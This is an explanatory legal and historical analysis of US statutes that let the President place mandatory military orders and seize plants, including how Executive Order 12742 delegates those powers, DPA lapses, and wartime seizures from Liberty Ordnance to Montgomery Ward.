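Courts have sometimes required a declaration of war even when the statute did not mention one. Federal law gives prosecutors extra time to bring certain fraud cases when the United States "is at war". One court held that the Gulf War of 1990–91 did not qualify, although Congress had authorized it. In 2008 Congress extended the law to conflicts it has authorized. But courts have applied the military's version of the rule, which uses almost the same phrase, to hostilities that began without a declaration or authorization.

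The law on courts-martial has a similar history. It used to let the military try civilians who accompanied forces in the field "in time of war", and courts limited this to wars that Congress had declared. Congress rewrote the provision in 2006 to cover declared wars and "contingency operations", a category that includes many undeclared conflicts. In trials of service members, military courts were more flexible and used practical tests to decide whether a war was going on.

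These cases don't settle what section 4882 means, but courts seem to have been strictest where a broad reading would have harmed civilians the most. A civilian tried by court-martial loses the right to a jury. A company could argue that section 4882 is comparable because it lets the government take civilians' property and imprison executives. The government would answer that the owner receives rent, and that a law for supplying an army in wartime would be nearly useless if it did not apply to a war the size of Korea. The government would probably win for a conflict that large, but the company would have a much better case if the only fighting was a few weeks of airstrikes.

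### When war is imminent

The words about imminent war made practical sense in June 1916. Europe had been at war for almost two years, and the United States would stay neutral for another ten months. Shell production takes time to start, so Congress presumably did not want the Army to wait for a declaration of war before placing orders.

"Imminent" should still mean more than possible, since Congress has used looser terms in other laws. The President may direct railroads to favor certain traffic in time of "threatened war", and may take control of some communications facilities after proclaiming a "state or threat of war". If an enemy fleet were assembling and an attack seemed likely within days or weeks, war would clearly be imminent. A long rivalry with China in which officials thought war likely within the next decade would probably not qualify. If it did, the condition would almost always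 be met and would limit very little.

The War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law on sending American forces into combat, has a similar phrase. It applies where "imminent involvement in hostilities is clearly indicated by the circumstances" (U.S. Code, 1994). "Hostilities" is a lower bar than "war", since a single exchange of fire may count. A President who reports to Congress that hostilities are imminent has therefore not shown that war is imminent, although the government would cite the report.

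### Who decides, and when a war ends

Unless a statute provides otherwise, the executive branch makes the initial decision about whether a war exists or is imminent, and neither section 4882 nor the Navy statute provides otherwise. The President does not have to issue a proclamation or report to Congress. By contrast, a President who uses emergency powers must publicly declare the emergency and name the statutes he intends to use, and the emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. Under section 4882, a company might not learn that the President considers war imminent until the order arrives. A court may still be able to review the President's judgment.

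A declared war legally continues until a treaty or an act of Congress ends it, which can be long after the fighting stops. The state of war with Germany lasted until July 1921, more than two and a half years after the armistice, and the one with Japan until April 1952. A power that depends on "time of war" could remain available that whole time unless Congress cut it off. Congress did this to part of the Navy statute by passing an act that treated July 25, 1947 as the end of the war for the statute's provisions on acquiring ships.

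An undeclared war usually has no comparable legal end, which helps a company once the fighting stops. The government might then argue that a new war is imminent because the ceasefire is fragile.

### The hostilities with Iran in 2026

Congress did not declare war on Iran in 2026, so the hostilities could support an order only if they amounted to a war in fact or made one imminent. Neither point is settled. A court would probably give more weight to the scale and length of the fighting than to what officials called it.

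The executive branch's description of the fighting would still be evidence, but officials have reasons to describe it differently for different purposes. The War Powers Resolution generally requires the President to end American involvement in hostilities after 60 days unless Congress has declared war, authorized the action or extended the period. This encourages an administration to describe its operations as limited, while one that wanted to seize a plant would have reason to call them a war. If it had told Congress that a campaign fell short of war, a company could quote that statement against it. A formal finding made for the purpose of section 4882 would help the government more than calling the campaign a "war" in a speech.

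If a conflict does count, the President could also order goods for use elsewhere, because the section does not require them to be used against that enemy. During a war with Iran, the President could in principle order batteries for troops in Korea, as long as the batteries were "necessary".

### The Navy statute

The Navy seizure power, section 82 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, became law on March 4, 1917, about a month before the United States entered the First World War. It applies "in time of war" and does not mention imminent war. Congress had included imminent war in the Army's law only nine months earlier, so a court would be unlikely to read it into the Navy's.

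The Navy statute's definitions are broad. A "ship" includes any aircraft, and a "factory" includes any "building used for manufacture, assembling, construction, or any process". "War material" covers arms, ammunition, stores, supplies and equipment for ships and airplanes, along with "everything required for or in connection with the production thereof". It is unclear whether "for ships and airplanes" limits the whole list or only "equipment". Batteries for a submarine would qualify on either reading. Batteries for Army radios might count as "supplies" if the phrase limits only "equipment", but the power to seize a factory after a refused order covers only factories equipped to make ships or war material "for the Navy".

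The statute gives the President four powers, including the powers to place an order that takes priority over all of a company's other work and to take possession of its factory if it does not comply. A company can lose its factory if it "refuses or fails" to give the order preference. If it does give the order preference, it can lose the factory only by refusing to supply the goods at the price the President sets. A company that gives the order preference but, despite an honest effort, fails to produce the goods should therefore keep its factory under this statute too.

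The President can also modify or cancel "any existing contract" for ships or war material. The wording isn't limited to the government's own contracts, so he could apparently cancel a foreign customer's order at an American shipyard to free up space for the Navy. If a contractor does not comply with a modified contract, the President can take its factory. He can also claim all or part of the output of a factory that makes ships or war material, without first placing an ordinary order.

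The requisition clause is the broadest. It lets the President take over "any factory", or part of one, even if the owner has not refused an order, and without the findings that the DPA's old requisition title required. In wartime, the distinction between refusing an order and failing to fill it might not matter for any owner whose plant counts as a factory.

Congress limited the clause on output to a factory "in which ships or war material are built or produced", but left those words out of the requisition clause, which covers "any factory". An owner outside the naval supply chain would still argue that "any factory" means one that makes ships or war material, since that is the subject of the section. A court might hesitate to let the President take every factory in the country under a century-old Navy law, but it would have to depart from the text to prevent it.

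Congress put few other limits in the section. Orders, changes to contracts and claims on output must stay within the money Congress has appropriated, but the requisition clause does not repeat that condition. The President sets the compensation, and an owner who thinks it is too low receives half of it at once and can sue for the rest.

A supplement to the U.S. Code printed after 1930, *Title 50.—War*, listed the section under "commandeering factories". The section's definitions have not changed since and still count the Canal Zone as part of the United States. Congress enacted similar provisions in a 1918 naval appropriation act but made them temporary, and they expired after the peace with Germany. The 1917 law survives because it had no such time limit.

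### The three statutes compared

The table sets the terms of the two wartime laws beside those of the Selective Service section, as they stand in the U.S. Code.

| | Selective Service seizure power | Wartime seizure power | Navy seizure power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Peace or war, if the President finds that prompt delivery serves national security | War, or war imminent | War |
| Subject of the order | Articles or materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces, or for atomic energy work | Necessary products or materials | Ships, aircraft and war material |
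| Trigger for seizure | "Refuses or fails" | "Refuses" | Refusal or failure to give preference or to follow a modified contract; refusal to supply; none for requisition |
| Property | Any plant, mine or other facility of the company | Any plant of the company that makes arms or necessary military supplies, or could readily convert to them | Any factory of the company, or part of one; for requisition, any factory at all |
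| Congressional check | Notice and a 60-day wait above $25 million; the one-House veto is very probably void | None in the section | Appropriations limit orders, contract changes and claims on output |
| Payment | Fair and just compensation for goods, and rent for the plant | Fair and just compensation for goods, and rent for the plant | Just compensation set by the President; an owner who disputes it gets half and can sue |
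| Maximum penalty | Three years in prison, $50,000, or both, for willful refusal or failure | Three years in prison and a fine, for failure to comply | None in the section |

A department that expected a refusal could cite more than one of these laws in the same order. Suppose the Army ordered $20 million of batteries during a tense standoff and cited both section 4882 and the Selective Service section. If a court later decided that war had not been imminent, the order could still stand under the Selective Service section, provided that Congress had authorized the purchase for the armed forces. An order for $100 million would have that protection only if the Army had also notified Congress and waited. Otherwise, the Army could defend the seizure only by persuading a court that war had been imminent.

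## Who may place the orders, and what happens when the Defense Production Act lapses

All three seizure statutes give their powers to the President, but since 1991 Executive Order 12742 has let four cabinet secretaries place mandatory orders under these laws. President George H. W. Bush issued it on January 8 of that year, as American forces prepared to fight Iraq. Congress had let the DPA lapse the previous October, so the Pentagon had lost its usual way of putting military orders first, and Bush turned to the older laws.

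### Who may place an order

The executive order, reprinted in the U.S. Code beneath the Navy statute, divides the authority to place orders among four secretaries. The Secretary of Agriculture places orders for food, the Secretary of Energy for energy, the Secretary of Transportation for civil transportation, and the Secretary of Commerce for all other goods, which would include the Army's radio batteries. The Secretary of Defense is not among them, although the armed forces are the main customer. But the four secretaries may delegate their authority to other agencies, and Commerce already lets the Defense Department put priority ratings on its own contracts.

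Before anyone places an order under the 1948 Selective Service law, the Secretary of Defense must determine that prompt delivery of the goods "for the exclusive use of the armed forces" is in the interest of national security. The Secretary of Energy makes this determination for atomic energy programs. An executive order can't widen a statute, so the law's limit on the goods still applies.

The secretaries may place orders under the wartime and Navy powers only after the President has made "the statutorily required determination". The Navy statute requires the President to determine what the government needs. The Title 10 section does not expressly require a finding, so there the phrase presumably means a decision that the country is at war or that war is imminent.

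Bush also gave the Secretary of Defense a way to hurry the other departments. If the Secretary asks a department such as Commerce to order particular goods, it has ten days to place the order or refer its disagreement to the President's national security adviser. The adviser must ensure an "expeditious resolution" but has no fixed deadline. The ten-day limit does not shorten the 60-day wait for Selective Service orders above $25 million, because Congress set that wait by statute.

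### The power Bush withheld

Bush delegated the power to place orders under all three statutes "except for the taking authority". If the battery maker refused the order, the Secretary of Commerce could refer the case for prosecution but could not take the plant. The President would have to decide to take it, probably in a new executive order that identified the plant and the agency that would run it.

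The division makes sense because mandatory orders are routine, while a seizure would be rare and would probably end up in court. The division also gives the company some time to negotiate after a refusal. But a President could remove this safeguard without Congress by amending the executive order.

A company would have trouble enforcing the executive order's procedures because the order's last section provides that it creates no rights enforceable against the government. The company could not, for example, defeat an order for batteries by showing that Commerce took 12 days instead of 10. It would have a much stronger case if a secretary seized its plant without the President's decision, because the seizure statutes give that power to the President and the company could argue that the secretary lacked statutory authority.

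### Whether later orders changed it

The Federal Register's *1991 George H.W. Bush Executive Orders* lists only one amendment to Executive Order 12742, from February 2003. The amendment updated the order to reflect the creation of the Department of Homeland Security, whose Secretary now coordinates new findings and regulations among the departments.

In 2026, President Donald Trump signed two orders with the same title that changed the DPA delegations in Executive Order 13603, the 2012 order that the law firm Covington describes as the government's operating manual for the DPA. The White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026), signed on March 13, gave the Secretary of Energy some powers over domestic energy supply that had belonged to Commerce. The White House order of September 8 let the Secretary of the Interior place energy orders independently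 of the Secretary of Energy. Neither order amended Executive Order 12742, so the department responsible for some goods now depends on which law is used to place the order.

| Goods | Orders under the DPA | Orders under the seizure statutes |
|---|---|---|
| Food | Agriculture | Agriculture |
| Energy | Energy and Interior | Energy |
| Civil transportation | Transportation | Transportation |
| Health | Health and Human Services | Commerce |
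| Water | Defense | Commerce |
| Other goods | Commerce | Commerce |

The difference could cause trouble if the DPA lapsed. Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026) reported on December 3 that Interior had just adopted its own rules for rated energy orders. Companies will generally have 15 working days to accept or reject a DO-rated order and 10 for a DX-rated one. In a lapse, Interior could not place new orders under the older statutes unless the Secretary of Energy delegated some authority to it. Commerce would have authority to order military medicines, but DPAS does not apply to health resources unless the departments agree otherwise.

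The executive order also cites Title 10 sections 4501 and 9501, which Congress repealed in 1993, so a company could argue that the delegation ended with them. The government would probably win by answering that Congress had re-enacted essentially the same power. The President could avoid the argument by updating the order or by personally directing a department head to act.

### How the DPA's rules carry over

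In January 1991 the government did not have time to write new rules for the older statutes, so Bush issued Executive Order 12742, under which the DPA rules on priority orders also implement those statutes "to the extent authorized by law". He also kept existing DPA orders in force to the extent that any law supported them.

The second of these clauses would do little to support a seizure, because the Selective Service law requires notice that an order is placed under that law. If an agency had sent a company an order in November 1990 that cited only the lapsed DPA, Bush's executive order two months later could not have supplied the missing notice, so the President could not have taken the company's plant for refusing.

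The executive order also preserved the Pentagon's findings about which military programs deserve priority, but only those made before January 1991. The Pentagon has since revised its programs, and the missile category, for example, now also covers space. An order for missiles could probably rely on the old finding, but an order for satellites might need a new one.

DPAS now refers to the older laws directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the system, lists all three seizure statutes and Executive Order 12742 among the regulation's authorities in *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024). That document still cites the wartime power by its old number, 2538. eCFR's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, an online text of the regulation, states that the President has delegated the priority powers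 of "the Selective Service Act and related statutes" to Commerce. A program can also qualify for priority through a finding under the Selective Service Act instead of the DPA.

The regulation is not entirely consistent, though, because it defines "priorities authority" as Commerce's authority under section 101 of the DPA, without mentioning the older laws. During a lapse, a company could argue that Commerce no longer had any priorities authority. That argument is weak, because the provisions on purpose and delegation expressly address the Selective Service Act and would have little effect under that reading.

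### What a company would see on the order

A rated order for the Army's batteries has four required parts:

- a priority rating such as DO-A7, in which "A7" is the code for military electronics and communications equipment;
- a delivery date, for which "as soon as possible" is not enough;
- the signature or electronic name of someone authorized to place rated orders;
- the standard statement that the recipient must follow the DPAS regulation.

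The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Introduction to the Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2024), a training course for companies, tells them not to accept an order that is missing any of these and to ask the customer for a complete one.

None of the four parts identifies the statute behind the order. A battery maker could therefore receive a valid rated order without knowing whether the government could seize its plant if it refused. To use the Selective Service power, the agency would have to add something to the standard form, such as a sentence saying it was placing the order under 50 U.S.C. 3816.

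If the agency forgot, the government could argue that the standard statement was enough notice, because it directs the company to a regulation that cites the Selective Service Act. But the regulation also cites the DPA and several other laws, so a company reading it would not know which law applied. A court would probably insist on more specific notice before letting the government take a plant.

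### Two lapses and three extensions

The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) counts at least 53 renewals of the DPA since 1950 and at least two lapses in the past 40 years. The first lasted from October 1990 to August 1991, through the whole Gulf War. The second began after September 30, 2025, and ended that November. Since then, Congress has passed only short extensions.

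| When Congress acted | Law | New end date |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Stopgap funding law | January 30, 2026 |
| December 2025 | Annual defense authorization act | September 30, 2026 |
| Before the September 2026 deadline | Stopgap funding law for 2027 | December 11, 2026 |

A single sentence in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) makes the most recent change, moving the DPA's deadline from September to December. The House took up the Senate's version on September 1 (Congressional Record, 2026). The administration has continued to use the DPA since the old deadline passed. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* reported in October on a plan to spend DPA money on raising refinery output, and Interior's new rules followed in December.

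Until December 11, the stopgap also generally bars the Pentagon from using the stopgap's money to start producing items that had no production funding in fiscal year 2026 or earlier. The Pentagon should be able to place a mandatory order for an established type of battery, but an order for an entirely new type might have to wait for a full-year budget, whichever statute it used.

### Whether agencies could issue new rated orders in a lapse

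During the 2025 lapse, the law firm Haynes Boone advised contractors in *Defense Production Act Lapse* that agencies could not issue new rated contracts, or add ratings to existing ones, until Congress renewed the DPA. Contracts that already had ratings would stay in effect, because the DPA protects obligations entered into before it expires. The firm thought agencies could arguably also place new orders under existing rated contracts that let them order goods as needed.

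The advice is sound for the DPA, the only law it covers, but too broad for all rated orders. A President issued Executive Order 12742 to place priority orders during a lapse, and DPAS provides for orders under the Selective Service Act. If the Army had needed $20 million of batteries in October 2025, and Congress had authorized the purchase for the armed forces, the Secretary of Defense could have made the required finding and an agency could have issued a new rated order. A company that relied on the law firm's advice and refused the order would have risked a felony charge and the loss of its plant.

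Still, the older laws could replace only part of the DPA:

- **Subcontractors.** Under DPAS, a company that receives a rated order must place rated orders with its own suppliers. Executive Order 12742 lets officials pass their authority only to other parts of the government, so the battery maker probably could not use the Selective Service law to put its order for lithium cells ahead of a supplier's other work. Commerce and the Pentagon estimate that about 400,000 rated orders a year reach suppliers this way, in addition to about 400,000 contracts that the Pentagon rates itself.
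- **Services and civilian programs.** An agency could not use the Selective Service law for repair services or disaster relief.
- **Large orders.** If the Pentagon had notified Congress of a $100 million battery order on October 1, 2025, it could not have placed the order until December 1 at the earliest. By then the DPA was back in force.
- **Protection from customers.** The DPA's shield against customers' claims does not expire in a lapse, but it would not cover a company filling a Selective Service order.

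There is little public evidence of what agencies did in either lapse. In 1991 the government clearly thought the older statutes could support priority orders, but Executive Order 12742 does not show that anyone placed one. Such an order goes to a single company and may leave no public record unless the company refuses it and the dispute reaches a court. Agencies had less reason to place priority orders in 2025, because the lapse coincided with a government shutdown that delayed much new contracting.

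Agencies' habits may have mattered as much as the law. Commerce's training course traces DPAS to the DPA and Executive Order 13603, and doesn't present the Selective Service Act as a separate basis for orders. A contracting officer trained that way would probably have stopped issuing new ratings when the DPA expired. Haynes Boone's advice may therefore have been a good prediction of agencies' behavior, even though it overlooked what the law still allowed.

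### The December deadline and the pending bill

The DPA will lapse again after December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it. The DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688) would renew it until September 30, 2031, but the bill has made little visible progress since the House Financial Services Committee approved it in April. The Congressional Research Service found no Senate companion bill as of August 13. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. Another short extension could keep the current DPA in force in the meantime.

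The bill could make the Selective Service power more important even if the DPA doesn't lapse. It would restrict DPA priority orders to emergencies and disasters, so the Pentagon might need the 1948 law for other peacetime orders. The effect may be small, because a President who wanted to keep using the DPA could declare a national emergency and argue that the order would help address it.

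## How plant seizures worked in the two world wars

American Presidents seized plants dozens of times during the two world wars, under laws much like today's. Most of the seizures began with a strike, or with a company or union that would not obey a government labor board. Very few began because an owner refused to make something for the military, and in at least one case the plant was in full production when the Army seized it.

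### The First World War

Justice Felix Frankfurter attached a list of past seizures to his opinion in a 1952 U.S. Supreme Court case about steel mills. He counted eleven seizures of industrial facilities by President Woodrow Wilson, under powers that Congress had granted or that Wilson claimed it had granted. In several of them, the government took over space. In December 1917 the War Department took a carpet mill in Lowell, Massachusetts, so that the United States Cartridge Company could make cartridges there. Over the next few months it took premises in Hoboken, New Jersey, for another cartridge maker, Remington. The stated reason in these cases was that the government needed the premises, and Frankfurter mentioned no refused order.

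The War Department seized the Liberty Ordnance Company's plant in Bridgeport, Connecticut, in January 1918 because the company had not delivered the 75-millimeter guns it had contracted to make. Liberty was short of money and had other difficulties, and it seems to have been unable to make the guns rather than unwilling. The department had the American Can Company run the plant and kept possession until May 1919, six months after the armistice. Section 120 of the National Defense Act, the 1916 forerunner of today's wartime seizure power, allowed seizure only after a refusal. The seizure order cited only the "Constitution and laws", so it is hard to tell which statute the department relied on.

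The government seized the Smith & Wesson gun plant in Springfield, Massachusetts, over labor relations. In August 1918 the company told the Secretary of War and the National War Labor Board, which ruled on wartime labor disputes, that it would not accept the board's decision about its workers. According to a news report of August 30, *Smith & Wesson Enter a Protest*, the company called the board's approach "fantastic" and claimed that its own methods had kept it unusually free of labor trouble. President Wilson approved the takeover in September. The New Zealand Herald's *Disloyal Strikers* (1918) reported the takeover along with Wilson's rebuke to strikers who had defied the same board, and presented the two as proof that he would deal drastically with either side.

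Lawyers later disagreed about whether any statute had authorized the Smith & Wesson seizure. Section 120 applied to an owner who refused an order, but Smith & Wesson's dispute was over how it dealt with its employees. In 1944 Attorney General Francis Biddle told Congress that none of the First World War seizure laws could support the takeover, and he cited it as evidence that Presidents can seize plants without a statute. Frankfurter answered that the officers who took the plant had believed, rightly or wrongly, that they were acting under a statute. Biddle was defending another seizure at the time, so his argument deserves some suspicion, but he had a point that the law fit the dispute poorly.

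### Section 9 and the seizures of 1941

Congress created a new seizure power on September 16, 1940, in section 9 of the Selective Training and Service Act, the country's first peacetime draft law. The President could take a plant that made necessary supplies, or could readily convert to making them, if its owner refused to prioritize or fill a government order. Today's Selective Service seizure power descends from this section. But the three defense plants that President Franklin Roosevelt seized in 1941 were all in labor disputes, and none of their owners had refused a military order.

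The first seizure was at North American Aviation, on the West Coast, in June. Its workers had gone on strike in defiance of a mediation agreement. According to *The Army and Industrial Manpower*, an official Army history, the War Department's only aim was to keep aircraft production going. The head of the draft told local boards to cancel the deferments of workers whose strikes impeded the defense program, and Los Angeles boards had already begun reclassifying the North American strikers. The workers returned, and production resumed under the Army.

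In August the Navy took over the Federal Shipbuilding and Drydock Company in Kearny, New Jersey, after the company refused a recommendation from the National Defense Mediation Board and its workers struck in response. Time's *Navy Moves In* explained that the union had promised not to strike and wanted "union security" in return, meaning some protection for its membership. Wages and hours were not in dispute. The article added that this time labor cheered the takeover. In *Executive Order 8868*, Roosevelt (1941) told the Navy to produce the ships the company had contracted to build, and to stay until the President decided that private operation would again be consistent with defense needs.

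The third seizure, of the aircraft parts company Air Associates in Bendix, New Jersey, shows how far the government would go to change a company's management. The company held about $1.4 million in Army contracts. Its managers kept challenging the union's certification and refused to cooperate with mediators, and strikes delayed deliveries. The Army Air Forces threatened to cancel the contracts, then found it could not quickly get the parts elsewhere. Time reported that some 2,100 soldiers with machine guns and fixed bayonets arrived at the gates on October 31.

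The Army ran production but stayed out of the wage talks so that neither side would regard it as an ally. The company's finances improved with advance payments on the military contracts and easier terms from its bankers. The board reluctantly replaced the managers at the War Department's urging. The new president signed a union contract on December 26, and the Army left three days later. Within three months the company had fallen behind on production again, and it recovered only after the old managers regained control in April 1942. The seizure settled the labor dispute but did not give the government a better supplier.

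The legal basis for these three seizures was weak. The Army history traces the authority for the Air Associates seizure to section 9, but strikes had held up the company's deliveries, and nothing suggests that it had refused an order. Roosevelt's order for the shipyard cited no particular statute, only his powers under the Constitution and laws and as Commander in Chief. Frankfurter found that existing law had sanctioned only three of Roosevelt's twelve seizures before June 1943. Another six came after Congress declared war in December 1941, so the three from that summer and fall took place without statutory authority and before the declaration of war.

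### What Congress added in 1943

Congress supplied a clearer basis on June 25, 1943, with the War Labor Disputes Act, also called the Smith-Connally Act. It widened section 9 from plants that made necessary supplies to any "plant, mine, or facility" that could produce things required for the war effort or useful to it. It also let the President seize such a place because of a labor disturbance, whether the owner or the workers had caused it. He first had to find and proclaim three things:

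- a labor disturbance had interrupted operations;
- the interruption would unduly impede the war effort;
- seizure was necessary to keep the place running.

The government had to return the property within 60 days after it restored normal productive efficiency. During the seizure, wages and working conditions stayed as they were unless the National War Labor Board approved a change. Roosevelt had created the board in January 1942 and modeled it on the earlier one. The power to seize more plants ended when the President proclaimed the end of hostilities on December 31, 1946, and the power to keep operating those already seized ended six months later. Section 9 itself expired in March 1947. The 1948 law revived the power to seize plants over refused orders, but not the power to seize them over labor disturbances.

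In February 1944 Congress added a provision on prices to a tax law. A department that thought a supplier was charging too much could set a price, and the President could take the plant of a supplier that willfully refused to deliver at that price. That October the Navy took over the Lord Manufacturing Company of Erie, Pennsylvania, after it refused the Navy's prices.

### How many seizures, and for what

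*Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020) counts more than four dozen seizures in labor disputes during the Second World War. Blackman's book, the standard study of the subject, lists 71 presidential seizures in labor disputes across American history and examines 49 in which the government enforced a ruling that one side contested. The Independent Institute counts 28 seizures by President Harry Truman between April 1945 and August 1946. One seizure could cover a single factory or a whole industry, such as railroads or meatpacking, so the number of workplaces seized was much larger.

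These counts cover only labor disputes. Seizures over the supply of goods were far rarer, probably no more than a handful in the Second World War, and not all of those involved a refusal. In April 1942, for example, the Navy took over Brewster Aeronautical, which was behind on its aircraft deliveries. The Lord case is the clearest example of an owner refusing to supply the military on the government's terms, and that dispute was about money. The twelve seizures in the table show the range of causes but are not a representative sample.

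| Seizure | Immediate cause | Government possession |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty Ordnance | Company failed to deliver guns | January 1918 to May 1919 |
| Smith & Wesson | Company rejected a labor board decision | From September 1918 |
| North American Aviation | Strike in defiance of a mediation agreement | From June 1941 |
| Federal Shipbuilding | Company rejected a mediation board's recommendation; strike | From August 1941 |
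| Air Associates | Company would not cooperate with mediators; strikes | October to December 1941 |
| S. A. Woods | Company rejected a labor board order; no strike | August 1942 to August 1945 |
| Salem tanneries | Strikers ignored a labor board order to return | November to December 1943 |
| Fall River textile mills | Strike | From February 1944 |
| Montgomery Ward, Chicago | Company rejected a labor board order; strike | April to May 1944 |
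| Cleveland Graphite Bronze | Strike | September 1944, for about two months |
| Lord Manufacturing | Company refused the Navy's prices | From October 1944 |
| Montgomery Ward, nine cities | Company rejected labor board orders; strike in Detroit | December 1944 to October 1945 |

Companies had little reason to refuse military orders outright. The work usually paid well, and a manufacturer that turned it down in wartime would have looked unpatriotic. The government also had easier ways than seizure to apply pressure. Under the Second War Powers Act, which the U.S. Congress (1942) passed in March, the President could require companies to accept priority orders, and a willful refusal could bring a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The government could also ask a court for an injunction. The same law let the President allocate scarce materials, so a company that refused an order might have had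 trouble getting steel for its other customers.

Neither the mediation board of 1941 nor the War Labor Board could enforce its own decisions, so officials came to use seizure to enforce them. In November 1943 the Army took over thirteen leather tanneries in and around Salem, Massachusetts, that were processing leather for pocketbooks and other civilian goods. The War Department objected that this was not the Army's business, but Roosevelt overruled it. John Ohly, an official in the department's Labor Branch, wrote in a memo that "the government doesn't care about the production of these plants as such". It cared about the policy that nobody should stop work while a dispute was before the board.

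### Who ran a seized plant

In most cases the same people ran the plant before, during and after the seizure. *Government Seizures in Labor Disputes* (Willcox and Landis, 1948) found that government control was usually nominal. The standard executive order let an official take the plant and any other assets used in its operations, "wherever situated", hire workers, and exercise the company's contract rights. But most orders also directed the official to leave management in place as far as possible, and the government often appointed the company's president or another executive to manage the plant on its behalf. The main signs of the seizure were a flag, some placards and a few officers at the gate.

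A seizure was often enough to end a strike, because workers who would not give in to their employer could return to work for their country without appearing to back down. Except for the anthracite miners in 1945, wartime strikers always went back to work after a seizure. Strikes in seized plants were also illegal, although individuals could still quit. Officials could ask draft boards to review a striker's deferment, and when members of a San Francisco machinists' local refused to work overtime, the government denied them extra gasoline coupons.

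Workers at a seized plant kept their union rights, social security and workers' compensation, but did not become civil servants. The company's contracts stayed in force, and it kept paying taxes. Some executive orders barred creditors from seizing the company's property without the government's approval. A plant manager could not commit the United States to anything unless the agency in charge specifically directed it. To enforce a board order for back pay, the government could take the money from the plant's net operating income.

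The Army found that both sides tried to exploit a takeover. Managers saw a chance to punish strike leaders and tighten the rules, while unions hoped to get rid of hostile supervisors and win old grievances. For the first few days, the Army sometimes required managers to get its approval before imposing serious discipline. It tried to settle outstanding grievances before it left. Its guidance was to leave at the end of a shift if the government was funding operations, and during a shift if the company was.

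Some seizures ended quickly. At the Salem tanneries, where the owners cooperated, 82 percent of the workforce reported for work on the first day after the Thanksgiving weekend. The Army withdrew in December, after the breakaway union behind the strike joined a national federation. At Cleveland Graphite Bronze, an Army lieutenant colonel was in charge for about two months, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Cleveland Graphite Bronze Seizure*.

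A drawback of nominal control was that the government could end a strike without giving the workers anything in return. Truman's seizure of the railroads in May 1948 was an especially clear example. He could use a 1916 law that applied in time of war because no peace treaties had yet ended the Second World War. The railroads' managers stayed in charge and kept paying dividends, while a court barred the workers from striking on the ground that the United States was now their employer. The unions demanded that the government take control of the railroads' revenues as well as their workers, but it refused to bargain and left the unions and the railroads to negotiate. Willcox and Landis thought a real seizure should at least replace the top executive with an independent government manager.

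### S. A. Woods, 1942 to 1945

The government had to do much more when owners refused to cooperate. The S. A. Woods Machine Company of South Boston made woodworking machinery, electric motors and, from about 1940, artillery shells. In 1942 its union asked for three things the company rejected: arbitration of all disputes under the contract, a procedure for changing production rates, and "maintenance of membership", a rule that union members had to stay in the union until the contract expired. On August 1 the War Labor Board ordered the company to accept all three. The company's president, Harry Dodge, refused and invited the government to test the order in court. The board replied that courts could not review its decisions.

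The union held off striking because the board had promised to enforce its order. The War Department acted partly because it expected a strike if the government did nothing. Roosevelt signed the executive order on August 19, and Major Ralph Gow arrived with about 200 military police shortly before eight that evening. HUB History's *When the US Army Invaded South Boston*, which quotes extensively from Ohly's history *Industrialists in Olive Drab*, describes soldiers with rifles and submachine guns in every department while the night shift kept working.

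Dodge offered to cooperate if the Army took only the shell plant. Gow at first limited the seizure to that plant and the company's records, but the next morning the War Department extended it to the machinery and motor plants, which had no part in the dispute. Dodge called this punitive. On Friday, two days after the takeover, Gow removed Dodge and the general manager.

The Army then had to run the business itself:

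- **Accounts.** It audited the company's books and put Gow's name on invoices and bills.
- **Staff.** The workers' pay now came from the government, and Gow negotiated with insurers to maintain their accident and health coverage.
- **Suppliers and customers.** The new managers assured suppliers that they would be paid and customers that their orders were still coming.

Army lawyers doubted that the government could legally achieve the seizure's purpose. They did not know whether it could require people on a federal payroll to remain in a union, or use federal money to cover a pay increase that Woods had agreed to backdate. The directors of Air Associates had been persuaded to replace that company's leadership, but the directors of Woods could not be, because Dodge and the vice president held a controlling interest.

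In late September the War Department decided to bring in the Murray Company of Texas, which made cotton-processing machinery, after checking with the union that Murray's labor record was good. The government also condemned the property, acquiring a temporary leasehold through a legal proceeding, apparently because seizure alone was not a sufficient basis for the arrangement. Murray rented the buildings and machinery, took over most of the inventory at cost and received shell contracts like those Woods had held. It signed a union contract with all of the board's terms, and the troops left in mid-October. The government had done something similar with Liberty Ordnance in 1918, but the War Department never used this method again.

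The seizure lasted just over three years, continuing long after the Army stopped needing the shells. The Ordnance Department could buy them more cheaply elsewhere and repeatedly asked to end the contracts. But lumber mills badly needed Woods machines and spare parts, and Murray did not want to make those machines and parts without the more profitable shell work. War Department officials also thought that closing the plants would damage the government's labor policy, so they told the Ordnance Department to keep buying shells. Woods got its property back at the end of August 1945, sued for its losses and eventually won $889,743.73.

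### Montgomery Ward, 1944 and 1945

Montgomery Ward was a much larger business that did little manufacturing. It sold goods by mail and through about 600 stores, and employed 78,000 people. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, despised unions and Roosevelt's New Deal. In early 1944 he refused to extend a contract with the union in Chicago, arguing that the union no longer represented most of the workers, and then rejected a War Labor Board order to extend the contract until a new election. The union went on strike on April 12, and on April 25 Roosevelt ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over the Chicago properties.

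Avery would not leave his office, so on April 27 two soldiers carried him out in front of a newspaper photographer. The picture made him a sympathetic figure, and about 60 percent of Americans told Gallup that the seizure was a mistake. Waxman and Weitzman point out that the seizure also accomplished little, because Avery could still direct most of the company's affairs by telephone. The government left in less than two weeks, as soon as the workers had voted. The union won the vote, but Avery still refused to extend the old contract.

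By December the company was defying the board over workers in several cities, and employees at four Detroit stores were on strike. In a statement reproduced by the American Presidency Project, Roosevelt complained that Avery's attitude had already forced two seizures. The other was of a Ward manufacturing division in Illinois, which the War Department had been running since May. This time he chose the Army to run the stores too. The War Department protested that running a mail-order business would damage its prestige and take troops away from the war. The other officials answered that the Commerce Department had already failed at it.

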